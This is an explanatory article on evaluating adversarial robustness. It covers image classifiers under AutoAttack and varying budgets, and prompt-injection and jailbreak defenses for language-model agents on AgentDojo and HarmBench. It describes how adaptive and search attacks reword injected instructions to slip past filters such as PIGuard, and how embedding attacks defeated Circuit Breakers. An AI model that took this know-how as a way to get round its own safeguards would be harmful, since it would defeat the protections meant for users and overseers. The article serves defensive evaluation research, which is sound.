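Researchers call this gradient masking. Few developers do it on purpose, but many plausible defenses cause it. Rounding pixel values creates flat steps where the gradient is zero, randomness makes the gradient differ from one run to the next, and a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode.

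*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Its new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, by recovering a usable gradient for each. If a defense contained a step without a slope, the attack used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the gradient, and if the defense was random, the attack averaged over many runs.

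Adversarial training survived that round of attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that, in vision, only adversarial training that optimizes the attack inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only for the space of attacks used in training. It adds no component that interferes with the gradient. It generates its training examples by attacking the current model, so it makes progress only if the gradients an attacker would use remain useful.

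The protection from adversarial training depends on the attack used in training. If developers use a very weak attack, the model can learn to defeat that attack without becoming robust, and a test with a similar attack will overstate its robustness. Nasr and colleagues warn that training against weak or precomputed input changes quickly fails against an attacker who adapts.

### What AutoAttack did to published rankings

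*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which RobustBench later adopted. It was designed to catch problems of this kind without tuning for each defense. It includes two versions of PGD that set their own step size. One of them uses a loss that divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the loss. AutoAttack also includes FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square, a score-based search that needs no gradient.

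An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. If two attacks each break 30% of the images with no overlap, their combined rate is 60%, while the average of their rates is only 30%.

Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The reductions varied enough to change the models' ranking. Feature scattering, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, had a published robust accuracy of 60.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for the 2018 model of Madry and colleagues, the standard example of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, feature scattering scored 36.6%, below the Madry model's 44.0%.

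The published figures overstated the robustness of feature scattering by at least 24 points and that of the older model by at least 3. This 21-point difference exceeded feature scattering's published lead of 13.6 points, so the lead became a deficit of 7.4. Both models were adversarially trained, so the generally good record of adversarial training is weak evidence that any particular model is robust.

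A larger comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how much a whole ranking can shift. It evaluated 326 ImageNet classifiers, most of which have no defense. Its main measure of robustness combined accuracy under PGD with accuracy under FGSM, an older attack that takes a single gradient step, and divided the result by accuracy on unaltered images. When the evaluation was repeated with AutoAttack, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If the ranks behaved like those of two normally distributed scores, about 27% of all pairs of models would have switched order.

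| Group of models | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| A1 recipe, 600 passes through the data | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| A2 recipe, 300 passes | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| A3 recipe, 100 passes | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Transformers trained on ImageNet-1k | 0.21 | 0.09 |

*Accuracy under attack as a share of ordinary accuracy, averaged over each group, from Hesse and colleagues.*

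The A1, A2 and A3 recipes train classifiers without adversarial examples. Under FGSM and PGD, the A1 models look almost as robust as the adversarially trained ones and more than twice as robust as the transformers. Under AutoAttack, they lose nearly all of that apparent robustness and fall behind the transformers. These groups contain different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the recipes. The three recipes can be compared fairly with one another because they cover the same architectures. Among them, longer training appeared to improve robustness until AutoAttack removed the differences.

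Gradient masking would explain this pattern, since FGSM and PGD both depend on the gradient of the loss, but the figures alone don't prove it. The two evaluations also seem to have used different settings, because AutoAttack is stronger than FGSM or PGD and should not have raised the adversarially trained models' scores from 0.52 to 0.68 under the same limits. Some of the reordering may therefore come from the settings rather than the attacks.

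Hesse and colleagues report that AutoAttack sharply lowers the robustness scores of nearly all the models. The mean falls from 0.2 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. (The 0.03 cannot include the adversarially trained models, because eleven models averaging 0.68 would alone raise the standard deviation of all 326 above 0.11.) Their overall score combines robustness with eight other qualities, each measured in standard deviations from the mean. With almost every model near zero, the few robust ones are so many standard deviations above the rest that they take the top five places overall.

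They conclude that AutoAttack is not the most suitable test for their benchmark. That is reasonable for an overall score, since a single quality shouldn't decide it. But for someone choosing a classifier to withstand attacks, the collapse in scores under AutoAttack is the most useful result in the comparison, and the spread of scores under FGSM and PGD mostly didn't reflect real differences in robustness.

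### Averaging away a random defense

Randomness can mislead attackers who never compute a gradient. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, propose a defense, RLS, that multiplies all of the classifier's raw scores by a random factor $m$ and draws a new factor for each query:

$$z'=m\,z,\qquad m\sim\mathcal{U}(a,b),\quad a>0.$$

The label stays the same because every score is multiplied by the same positive factor. But a score-based attacker changes the picture slightly and checks whether the correct label's lead has shrunk. If the second query draws a smaller factor, the lead appears to shrink even when the change was useless.

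An attacker who knows this can send the same picture several times and average the replies. Averaging $k$ independent replies reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so the true direction becomes easier to see. Dashtbani and colleagues tried this with the Square attack on a ResNet-18 classifier and 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They compared RLS with three defenses that add noise in different places: RND adds it to the picture, Boundary Defense to the scores, and RFD inside the network.

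| Defense | One reply per picture | Ten replies averaged |
|---|---|---|
| RLS, factor from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5 | 55.5 |
| RLS, factor from 0.5 to 1000 | 36.3 | 42.5 |
| Boundary Defense | 56.5 | 69.9 |
| RND, weaker noise | 56.8 | 82.7 |
| RND, stronger noise | 57.0 | 74.2 |
| RFD | 58.9 | 71.6 |

*Attack success rate in percent, from Dashtbani and colleagues.*

With one reply per picture, the four rows for the older defenses are within 2.4 points of each other, and RFD is last. When the attacker averages ten replies, the rows spread over almost 13 points, and RND with weaker noise is last by a wide margin. Averaging lowers that defense's score by 26 points and RFD's by 13. The single-reply test did not show this difference, probably because a small amount of noise is enough to confuse an attacker who asks once but is also the easiest to average away.

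RLS keeps its lead in this table, although averaging is probably not the best attack on it. The same random factor multiplies every score in a reply, so it cancels when one difference between scores is divided by another:

$$\frac{z'_1-z'_2}{z'_1-z'_3}=\frac{m(z_1-z_2)}{m(z_1-z_3)}=\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}.$$

AutoAttack's scale-free loss relies on the same cancellation. An attacker who sees the scaled scores, as the threat model for RLS allows, could in principle recover a usable signal from a single reply. The noise that RND adds to an image doesn't cancel this way. The gap left by averaging could therefore be larger for RLS than for its rivals, in which case the table would still overstate how robust RLS is compared with them.

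RLS also ranks below AAA-sine under the ordinary Square attack but above it when each defense faces an attack tailored to it. AAA-sine is the defense whose displayed margin sometimes rises and sometimes falls as the true margin shrinks. On the same classifier with the same limits, Square succeeded 45.8% of the time against AAA-sine and 59.9% against RLS with factors from 0.5 to 10. Dashtbani and colleagues then wrote an attack for AAA-sine that changes direction whenever the search stalls, and it succeeded 81.4% of the time. Averaging, the attack tailored to RLS, succeeded 55.5% of the time, though in a separate and shorter run.

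AAA-sine thus goes from 14 points ahead when both defenses face the ordinary Square attack to 22 behind when it faces the tailored one. AAA-sine uses no randomness, so an attacker who knows the shape of its false scores can plan around them. But the size of its deficit is uncertain. Against the same version of RLS, Square succeeded 69.3% of the time on all 10,000 test pictures. NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from the scores, succeeded 79.4% of the time on 1,000 pictures, which would leave AAA-sine only 2 points behind. The version of RLS with factors up to 1000 was already slightly ahead of AAA-sine under the ordinary Square attack, which succeeded against it 43.1% of the time, so that version's lead doesn't depend on the tailored attack.

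### Static tests of AI agents favor filters

Most attacks on language models don't use gradients, so gradient masking matters less for these models. A more common reason that tests overstate the robustness of some defenses more than others is that developers build defenses around known attack texts and then test them on similar texts. A defense that has learned to recognize those texts scores much better than it would against new ones, while a defense that doesn't try to recognize them scores only slightly better.

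*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated banking, travel and office tasks while reading data that may contain an attacker's instructions. The static tests used five fixed attack templates on 420 cases. The adaptive tests used 40 cases and six attacks that revise the injected text based on the defended agent's responses.

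The evaluation covered seven existing defenses. Spotlighting marks text so that the model can distinguish data from instructions, and Sandwiching puts trusted reminders around the retrieved data. PromptGuard and PIGuard are screening filters. DataSentinel checks whether the data stops a model from repeating a secret word as instructed. MELON runs the agent again on a harmless substitute task and checks for the same actions, which would suggest that they were prompted by the data rather than the user. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore instructions in data. The evaluation also included RETA, the researchers' own defense, which trains the agent to check that each action follows from the user's request.

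| Defense | Qwen3-4B, static | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.5 | 30.5 | 35.0 |
| Spotlighting | 45.7 | 52.5 | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| Sandwiching | 25.5 | 27.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| PromptGuard | 31.2 | 57.5 | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| PIGuard | 5.7 | 50.0 | 3.1 | 35.0 |
| DataSentinel | 33.6 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| MELON | 6.0 | 30.0 | 6.4 | 32.5 |
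| MetaSecAlign | 4.5 | 25.0 | 9.3 | 20.0 |
| RETA | 3.3 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

*Highest success rate of any attack in each set, in percent, from the results of He and colleagues.*

For the seven existing defenses, the average worst result on Qwen rises from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama it rises from 12.4% to 23.9%. The increase varies widely by defense. On Qwen, it is 2 points for Sandwiching and 44 points for PIGuard.

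The seven defenses form 21 pairs. When adaptive attacks replace static ones on Qwen, 5 pairs change order, 15 keep it and one ends in a tie. On Llama, 13 pairs change order, and the two best defenses under static attacks, PIGuard and MELON, become the two worst. Under adaptive attacks on Llama, PIGuard does no better than having no defense. If the attacks are averaged instead, PIGuard goes from first of the seven to last on both models.

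Some of these reversals are fragile, because each of the 40 cases is worth 2.5 points and MELON trails Sandwiching on Qwen by one case. The reversal between PIGuard and Sandwiching is much more secure. On Qwen, all five static attacks succeeded less often against PIGuard than against Sandwiching. On Llama, four did and the fifth was a tie. All six adaptive attacks succeeded more often against PIGuard on both models.

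The cases changed along with the attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks. He and colleagues chose the 40 adaptive cases because the undefended model was already vulnerable on them. This choice alone could explain the reversal only if PIGuard's few static failures were concentrated in those 40 cases and Sandwiching's many static failures were mostly outside them. That is unlikely, since they chose the cases without looking at either defense.

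According to He and colleagues, PIGuard is weak because, as a filter, it is trained on a fixed set of injection templates and judges a text by whether it resembles them. An adaptive attacker keeps the goal and rewords the text until the resemblance is gone. Sandwiching doesn't check for suspicious features, so an attacker has none to avoid. A static attack fails against it by not distracting the model from the user's task, and rewording the text to evade a filter doesn't obviously fix that.

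A simpler explanation, that defenses with high static rates have less room to get worse, may apply to Spotlighting on Qwen, where the static rate was only 12 points below the undefended model's adaptive rate. It doesn't fit Sandwiching, whose rate had room to rise 32 points on Qwen but rose only 2, and had room to rise 25 on Llama but didn't rise.

### Training a language model on attacks

Training a model on attacks, like adding a filter, can make it seem safer than it is. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen on static attacks plus examples from an attacker model that had learned by trial and error. The attacker kept reusing two successful templates, so its examples added little variety. Across five attack families left out of the training, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search still succeeded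 on 40% of its cases. A tester's conclusion about whether the training helped would therefore depend on the attacks used.

The defense worked better when it was trained on more varied examples. The adaptive search succeeded 50% of the time when He and colleagues trained the defense only on static attacks, 17.5% when they used examples from an attacker rewarded for new strategies, and 7.5% with the full RETA method.

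In adversarial training for images, the attack targets the current model, so the examples change as the model improves. RETA's attacker, however, is trained against a frozen, undefended model. This could leave a gap, because the attacker never has to get around the defense that its examples help build.

### An adaptive attack can also leave a large gap

The adaptive attacks often failed even against undefended models. He and colleagues selected the 40 adaptive cases from those on which at least one simple static attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. An attacker who tried those static attacks in turn would therefore break essentially all 40. Yet none of the six adaptive attacks broke more than 57.5% of them on undefended Qwen, or more than 35% on undefended Llama.

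The gap on the defended models is unknown and could differ between defenses. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more often on average against PIGuard than against the undefended model (33.8% versus 32.1% on Qwen, and 18.8% versus 14.2% on Llama). A filter that blocks suspicious text should not make an agent easier to attack, so at least part of that difference is probably luck in the search. The results show that static testing overstated PIGuard's robustness, but they aren't strong enough to establish the true order of the defenses.

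Nasr and colleagues ran a similar search but allowed more attempts and used a much stronger model to propose the attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the small Qwen model that He and colleagues used. With no added defense, the search succeeded on all or nearly all of 80 AgentDojo cases against three of the four models, and on 75% against the fourth, GPT-5 Mini.

| Defense | Llama-3.3 70B, static | Llama-3.3 70B, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
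|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Sandwiching | 25 | 100 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 31 | 94 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 1 | 61 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 35 | 99 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 33 | 82 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 23 | 95 | 0 | 71 |

*Attack success rate in percent, from Nasr and colleagues. Protect AI and Model Armor are screening filters.*

These results put PIGuard ahead of Sandwiching again, by at least 20 points on each of the four models in the study. So PIGuard ranked higher under static attacks, Sandwiching ranked higher under the adaptive attacks of He and colleagues, and PIGuard ranked higher under the stronger search. He and colleagues had even based one of their attacks on the default settings that Nasr and colleagues used. An adaptive attack responds to the defense, but it may still be far from the worst case.

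The two studies used different agents and cases as well as different attackers, and PIGuard itself seems to have behaved differently. Llama-3.3 completed 30.9% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 56.7% without it, while He and colleagues saw no such loss on Qwen. A filter that blocks far more harmless text will usually block more attacks too.

An attacker's knowledge of a defense can by itself change the ranking. On Llama-3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON when it had no information about how MELON worked, so MELON ranked ahead of Model Armor, at 82%. When the search had a full description of MELON, it succeeded 95% of the time, and MELON fell behind Model Armor. A tester who used the same uninformed attack on every defense would have favored the one that depended most on secrecy.

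### New orders, and defenses that all fail

A stronger attack can reverse the order of two defenses, as it did with PIGuard and MELON on the smaller Llama. It can also show that defenses barely differ. On Llama-3.3, five of the seven external defenses had static attack success rates from 23% to 35%. Under the search attack, their rates were all between 94% and 100%, a range of about five cases out of 80. These differences are too small to help a buyer choose among the five, and none of them is worth relying on.

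The undefended row helps to tell these outcomes apart. PIGuard's 61% is far below the 100% without a defense, and Model Armor's 82% is a smaller but visible improvement. Spotlighting, at 99%, has no measurable benefit on that model. A ranking that includes both PIGuard and Spotlighting is still somewhat informative, as long as it doesn't put the defenses at the bottom in order.

On GPT-5 Mini, the stronger attack had the opposite effect. Static attacks succeeded 0% of the time with and without every defense, so they produced no ranking. With the search, success rates ranged from 47% to 81%. Part of that spread is noise, since Protect AI did six points worse than no defense, and Nasr and colleagues say that the search varies a lot between runs. Even so, Spotlighting's 47% and PromptGuard's 75% differ by about 22 cases, and the static test showed no difference between them.

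Nasr and colleagues compared the search with human attackers in 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defense. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The search therefore missed working attacks in the other 31%, so the 47% for Spotlighting may reflect the limits of the search as much as the strength of the defense.

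Human results are hard to use for ranking defenses because people choose how much effort to put in. For one task, participants attacked agents with and without the PromptGuard filter in separate challenges. On five of the six agents, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it, for example 23.8% compared with 9.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, and the two sets of submissions probably came from different people, or from the same people with more practice.

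Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses: three that rely on prompts, three that rely on training, four filters and two that rely on secret information. Most of them failed. Attacks that learned from feedback succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a prompt optimized to prevent harmful answers, and every time against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. A search attack succeeded 96% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign model, whose developers had reported 2% with static attacks. Because the tests differed, the gap between 96% and 98% cannot be used to rank MetaSecAlign above RPO.

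Companies also test their own models with attacks that adapt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google continuously runs such attacks against successive versions of Gemini. This should keep the attack gap smaller than a fixed test would. But older and newer versions may have faced different attacks, so a lower attack success rate against a newer version could reflect a better model or a less successful search for attacks.

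### Circuit Breakers

Circuit Breakers, the defense that retrains a model's internal representations, shows how much a single defense's measured robustness can vary with the attack. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues tested it against attackers who had the weights and could alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent pieces of text. Such attackers can choose values that no real text would produce. The attacks succeeded only 15.7% of the time on one model and 9.6% on the other.

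Later that year, Schwinn and Geisler repeated the test in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and reached a 100% attack success rate with a few simple changes to the embedding attack. The attacker had the same access and freedom to change the embeddings as before, so the original test had understated the attack success rate by 84 percentage points on one model and 90 on the other. A rival defense with an accurately measured attack success rate of 40% would have ranked well below Circuit Breakers before the new test and well above it afterward.

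An attacker who alters embeddings has to run the model directly, which a chatbot customer can't do. Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench with attacks written as ordinary text. Their attacker still needed more access than a customer has, because it used the model's probabilities for particular words as feedback. In 2025, researchers who spread each request over several conversation turns succeeded 54.2% of the time, and this kind of attack needs only the model's replies.

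An attacker with the weights would use the attack that succeeds every time, so the 54.2% doesn't mean that the defense had recovered from the earlier result. For a product that returns only text, the worst-case attack success rate is at least 54.2%, still more than three times the higher of the two original figures.

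## How the size of the attacker's budget changes the order

Changing an attack's budget can reverse the ranking of two defenses, even when the attack itself stays the same. The budget may be the size of the change allowed to a picture or the number of attempts. In the results grid, the same attack at two budgets takes up two rows.

### Robust accuracy as a curve

For an image $x$, let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel it, or zero if the classifier already gets it wrong. Robust accuracy at size $\varepsilon$ is the share of the $n$ test images that need a larger change than that:

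$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{x: d(x)>\varepsilon\}.$$

Plotting $\rho$ against $\varepsilon$ gives a robustness curve. It starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy and falls or stays flat as the attacker's budget grows. A leaderboard that uses one standard budget, like RobustBench, shows one point on each curve.

Suppose fooling classifier A takes a change of at least 0.6 on every image, while fooling classifier B takes only 0.3 on half of the images but 1.2 on the other half. When the attacker can make changes of up to 0.5, A labels every image correctly and B labels half of them correctly. When the limit is 0.8, A labels none correctly and B still labels half correctly. The ranking reverses because A is equally vulnerable on every image, while B's weakness is concentrated in half of them.

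*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that two classifiers' error curves can cross any number of times as the attack size grows. For any two finite lists of sizes with none in common, there is a set of data and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier makes fewer errors at every size on one list and the second makes fewer at every size on the other, even though both label all the unaltered data correctly. Testing at a handful of sizes therefore can't guarantee the order at the sizes in between. The proof uses artificial data, so it doesn't show that crossings are common.

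Such reversals occur in practice. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports a defense that was more accurate than PGD-AT, a standard adversarially trained model, when the attacker could change pixel values by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but less accurate at 0.15. Neither size is clearly the right one to use. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found no rigorous justification in the literature for the usual $\ell_\infty$ size of about 0.03, and suggests that the choice is purely empirical.

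### How far image classifiers move

*Adversarial Frontiers* covers 30 published robust classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 test images for each. Its seven attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so one run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. Like any measured robust accuracy, the estimate can be too high but not too low.

The researchers also ranked the classifiers with AutoAttack at ten attack budgets to see how much a leaderboard depends on its standard budget. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places across the range. Under $\ell_\infty$, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two.

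Some of this movement means little. At the standard $\ell_2$ size for CIFAR-10, which is 0.5, 14 of the 20 classifiers have robust accuracies between 58.3% and 70.4%. Their neighbors in the ranking are less than a point apart on average, so a classifier can move five places by gaining or losing a few points. Other moves are too large to explain that way:

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Rank at 0.5 | Index over all sizes | Rank on the index |
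|---|---|---|---|---|
| C19, trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes | 70.3 | 5 | 59.5 | 8 |
| C8, trained on $\ell_1$ changes | 62.2 | 14 | 73.9 | 3 |
| C9, trained on $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes | 58.9 | 15 | 60.4 | 7 |

*Three of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers under $\ell_2$ attacks, in percent, from* Adversarial Frontiers. *The ranks follow from its published scores.*

C19 leads C9 by more than 11 points at the standard budget, but their curves cross at a larger budget and C9 stays more accurate after that. C8 trails C19 by 8 points at the standard budget but is far ahead on the index, which covers the whole curve. A leaderboard that used only the standard budget would rank one of the pool's three best classifiers 14th.

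There is less evidence of crossings under $\ell_\infty$. *Adversarial Frontiers* reports only one pair that changes order beyond the standard size, and both models are for ImageNet. There may be other crossings. In its CIFAR-10 results, the classifier C6 scores lower than C4 at the standard size (66.7% versus 67.9%) but higher on the index (87.7 versus 83.8). C6 must therefore be ahead at some other size, so either the curves cross below the standard size or the paper undercounts the pairs that cross above it.

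### The Defense Optimality Index

The index in the table is the remedy that *Adversarial Frontiers* proposes. It replaces the single point with the area under the curve. To put the areas on a common scale, the researchers imagine a classifier that does as well on each image as the best real classifier in the pool does on that image. Its curve, $\rho^{*}$, is the defense frontier, and $\varepsilon_{\text{def}}$ is the size at which that curve reaches zero. The Defense Optimality Index of a classifier $f$ is

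$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\rho(\varepsilon;f)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\rho^{*}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

The formula has a simpler reading. An image with smallest change $d(x)$ counts as correct at every size from zero up to $d(x)$, so it adds exactly $d(x)/n$ to the area. The area is therefore the average smallest change, and

$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_x d(x;f)}{\sum_x \max_g d(x;g)},$$

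where $g$ runs over all the classifiers in the pool. In the example with classifiers A and B, the averages are 0.6 and 0.75, so B has the higher index.

*Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that the index still depends on the norm, the attacks and the classifiers in the pool. The pool matters least for a ranking. Adding a very strong classifier raises the shared denominator, which lowers all the existing scores but keeps them in the same order.

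The index removes the need to choose a budget size, but its users still have to choose a norm, and that choice greatly affects the ranking. C6 ranks first of 20 under $\ell_\infty$, 14th under $\ell_1$ and 16th under $\ell_2$. C8 ranks first under $\ell_1$ and 16th under $\ell_\infty$.

The index also depends on the attacks, because it uses the smallest change they found, which may not be the smallest that exists. The order of the defenses was nearly the same whether the combined attacks had 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. But all the attacks rely on gradients, so a defense that obscures its gradients would get a misleadingly high index, as the researchers acknowledge.

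Averaging over all sizes is also a choice, because it gives equal weight to each step along the scale, including sizes that a particular attacker could never use. C19 is a better choice than C8 for a buyer whose attacker can't go beyond 0.5, but the index ranks C8 higher. The index is useful when the attacker's limit is unknown, but a buyer who knows the limit can make a better choice by reading the curve at that point.

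### More room or more effort

A budget can also limit how long the attacker searches. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) kept the size of the change fixed and compared 10-step and 200-step PGD on 42 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. A model's performance under the shorter attack had essentially no rank correlation (−0.006) with how much robust accuracy it lost under the longer one. A measure of how far the shorter attack lowered the model's margin, scaled to the model, predicted the loss much better, with a correlation of 0.81.

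Rankings at two perturbation sizes can differ and both be right, because size is part of the threat model and each ranking applies to a different attacker. But the number of steps doesn't limit a real attacker who has the model's weights and can keep running the attack. If a ranking at 10 steps changes at 200, the 10-step ranking was wrong, because the shorter attack overestimated some models' robustness more than others'.

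Testing a language model with only a few attack attempts is realistic if the service closes accounts after a few suspicious requests. Otherwise, the test stops before a real attacker would have to.

### One attempt and many

Testers who attack a language model repeatedly report either coverage, the share of test cases broken at least once, or success per attempt, the share of all attempts that succeed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both. Individual attempts to elicit help with cyberattacks, influence operations and several other harms rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

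If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. Success rates measured with different budgets are therefore not directly comparable. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes results from Anthropic in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. With one attempt, the rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1%, so comparing that figure with the 15-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5 would hide most of the difference between the models.

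A formula that treats all test cases as equally hard usually overstates how quickly additional attempts break more of them. VentureBeat reports that in one setting, without safeguards, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. If every case had that chance of breaking on each attempt, 24 attempts would break 99% of them. In fact, 200 attempts broke only 78.6%. Some cases broke easily, which raised the average success rate, and others withstood every attempt.

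Two defenses with the same rate per attempt can have very different coverage, and a defense with a lower rate than another can have higher coverage.

### Calculating coverage at any number of attempts

A tester who has stored the results of $M$ attempts at each behavior can work out coverage for any smaller number $N$ without running anything again. Suppose $k$ of the $M$ attempts at one behavior succeeded. There are $\binom{M}{N}$ ways to pick $N$ of the attempts, and $\binom{M-k}{N}$ of them contain only failures. The chance that a random pick contains at least one success is one minus the ratio. Averaging over the set of behaviors $B$ gives

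$$\text{coverage}(N)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\left[1-\binom{M-k_b}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}\right].$$

If fewer than $N$ attempts failed, every pick includes a success and the bracket equals 1. Zhang and colleagues use this formula, which comes from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of 100 behaviors against two defenses, X and Y. Defense X has 12 breakable behaviors, and 2 of the 100 attempts succeed on each. Defense Y has 10 breakable behaviors, and 44 of the 100 attempts succeed on each.

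| Attempts allowed | Defense X | Defense Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 59 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 10.0 |

*Expected number of behaviors broken out of 100.*

With one attempt, X looks about 18 times as safe as Y. Nearly all of Y's weak behaviors break within ten attempts, and the share broken then stays flat. X's share keeps rising, passes Y's at about 59 attempts and ends higher. Testing with 100 attempts instead of 50 therefore changes the recommended defense from X to Y. A developer who sees the results for every budget before choosing which one to publish can make either defense look better.

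Besides the number of behaviors broken, a buyer might care about how many attempts it takes to break one. With $k$ successes among $M$ attempts in random order, the first success comes on average at position $(M+1)/(k+1)$. For a breakable behavior, that is about attempt 34 under X and attempt 2 under Y. If the service notices and stops an attacker after 20 failures, X is the better choice.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as broken only if all $k$ attempts succeed, so its success rate falls as $k$ grows. Under that rule X is never behind Y, because each behavior has only two successes and three attempts can't all succeed. The rule measures how reliably an attack works, so it doesn't show how well a defense holds up against an attacker who needs only one success.

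### SAGE and a filter on Gemma

The invented numbers closely follow a real case. Zhang and colleagues ran their fixed-form attack on Gemma-2-9B, defended separately by SAGE and by the LlamaGuard-3 filter, again with 10,000 attempts against each. With SAGE, 99.77% of attempts failed, compared with 95.56% with the filter. But the attack elicited 12 behaviors at least once with SAGE and 10 with the filter.

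Those percentages correspond to about 23 successful attempts against SAGE, or two for each broken behavior, and about 444 against the filter, or 44 for each. The attack was 19 times as successful per attempt against the filter, but with 100 attempts at each behavior, it broke no more behaviors against the filter than against SAGE.

The case doesn't show that the two defenses change order, though. Zhang and colleagues describe 12 against 10 as a gap that "this sample cannot order". The evidence for a reversal would be strongest if SAGE failed on all ten behaviors that the filter failed on, plus two others. Even then, if two equally good defenses differed on only two behaviors, both failures would fall on the same defense half the time. The gap is also smaller than the difference between SAGE's two earlier counts on Gemma.

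Coverage at the full number of attempts is noisy when most broken behaviors have only one or two successes. A behavior that breaks on 2% of attempts has a 13% chance of not breaking in 100 attempts, so a second run would produce a somewhat different list of broken behaviors. The success rate per attempt is much steadier, moving by at most 0.32 points in the repeated runs by Zhang and colleagues, far less than the 4-point gap between SAGE and the filter. SAGE's large lead at one attempt and the disappearance of that lead by 100 attempts are therefore both real.

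### A defense that mostly costs the attacker time

SemanticSmooth, another published defense, makes five paraphrases of each request, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority result. Against the same kind of attack, it cut success per attempt by about a third, from 49.95% to 32.55% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 49.73% to 33.09% on Qwen2.5-7B. Coverage over 100 attempts fell by only two points on Llama and four on Qwen, so the attacker needed slightly more attempts but still succeeded on nearly every request.

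On Gemma, SemanticSmooth also cut coverage from 97% to 54%, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Zhang and colleagues disclose that their version of the defense had an unfair advantage. They gave its internal judge the plain request, which a real defender would not have, instead of the attacker's disguised one. The weak results on Llama and Qwen therefore probably overstate how well SemanticSmooth works, and the better result on Gemma may be partly due to this advantage.

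Giving the attacker more attempts can narrow the gap between two defenses without reversing their order. On Llama, the attack's success rate per attempt was 7 times as high against SemanticSmooth as against SAGE, but its coverage was only 1.4 times as high.

### When 100 attempts are one attempt

The coverage formula works on any table of stored results, but it describes an attacker only if the attempts differ. Zhang and colleagues found that theirs at first did not. The fixed-form attack sent the same text every time, and they had set the model to always pick its most likely answer, so the 100 replies they collected for each behavior were in effect one attempt recorded 100 times.

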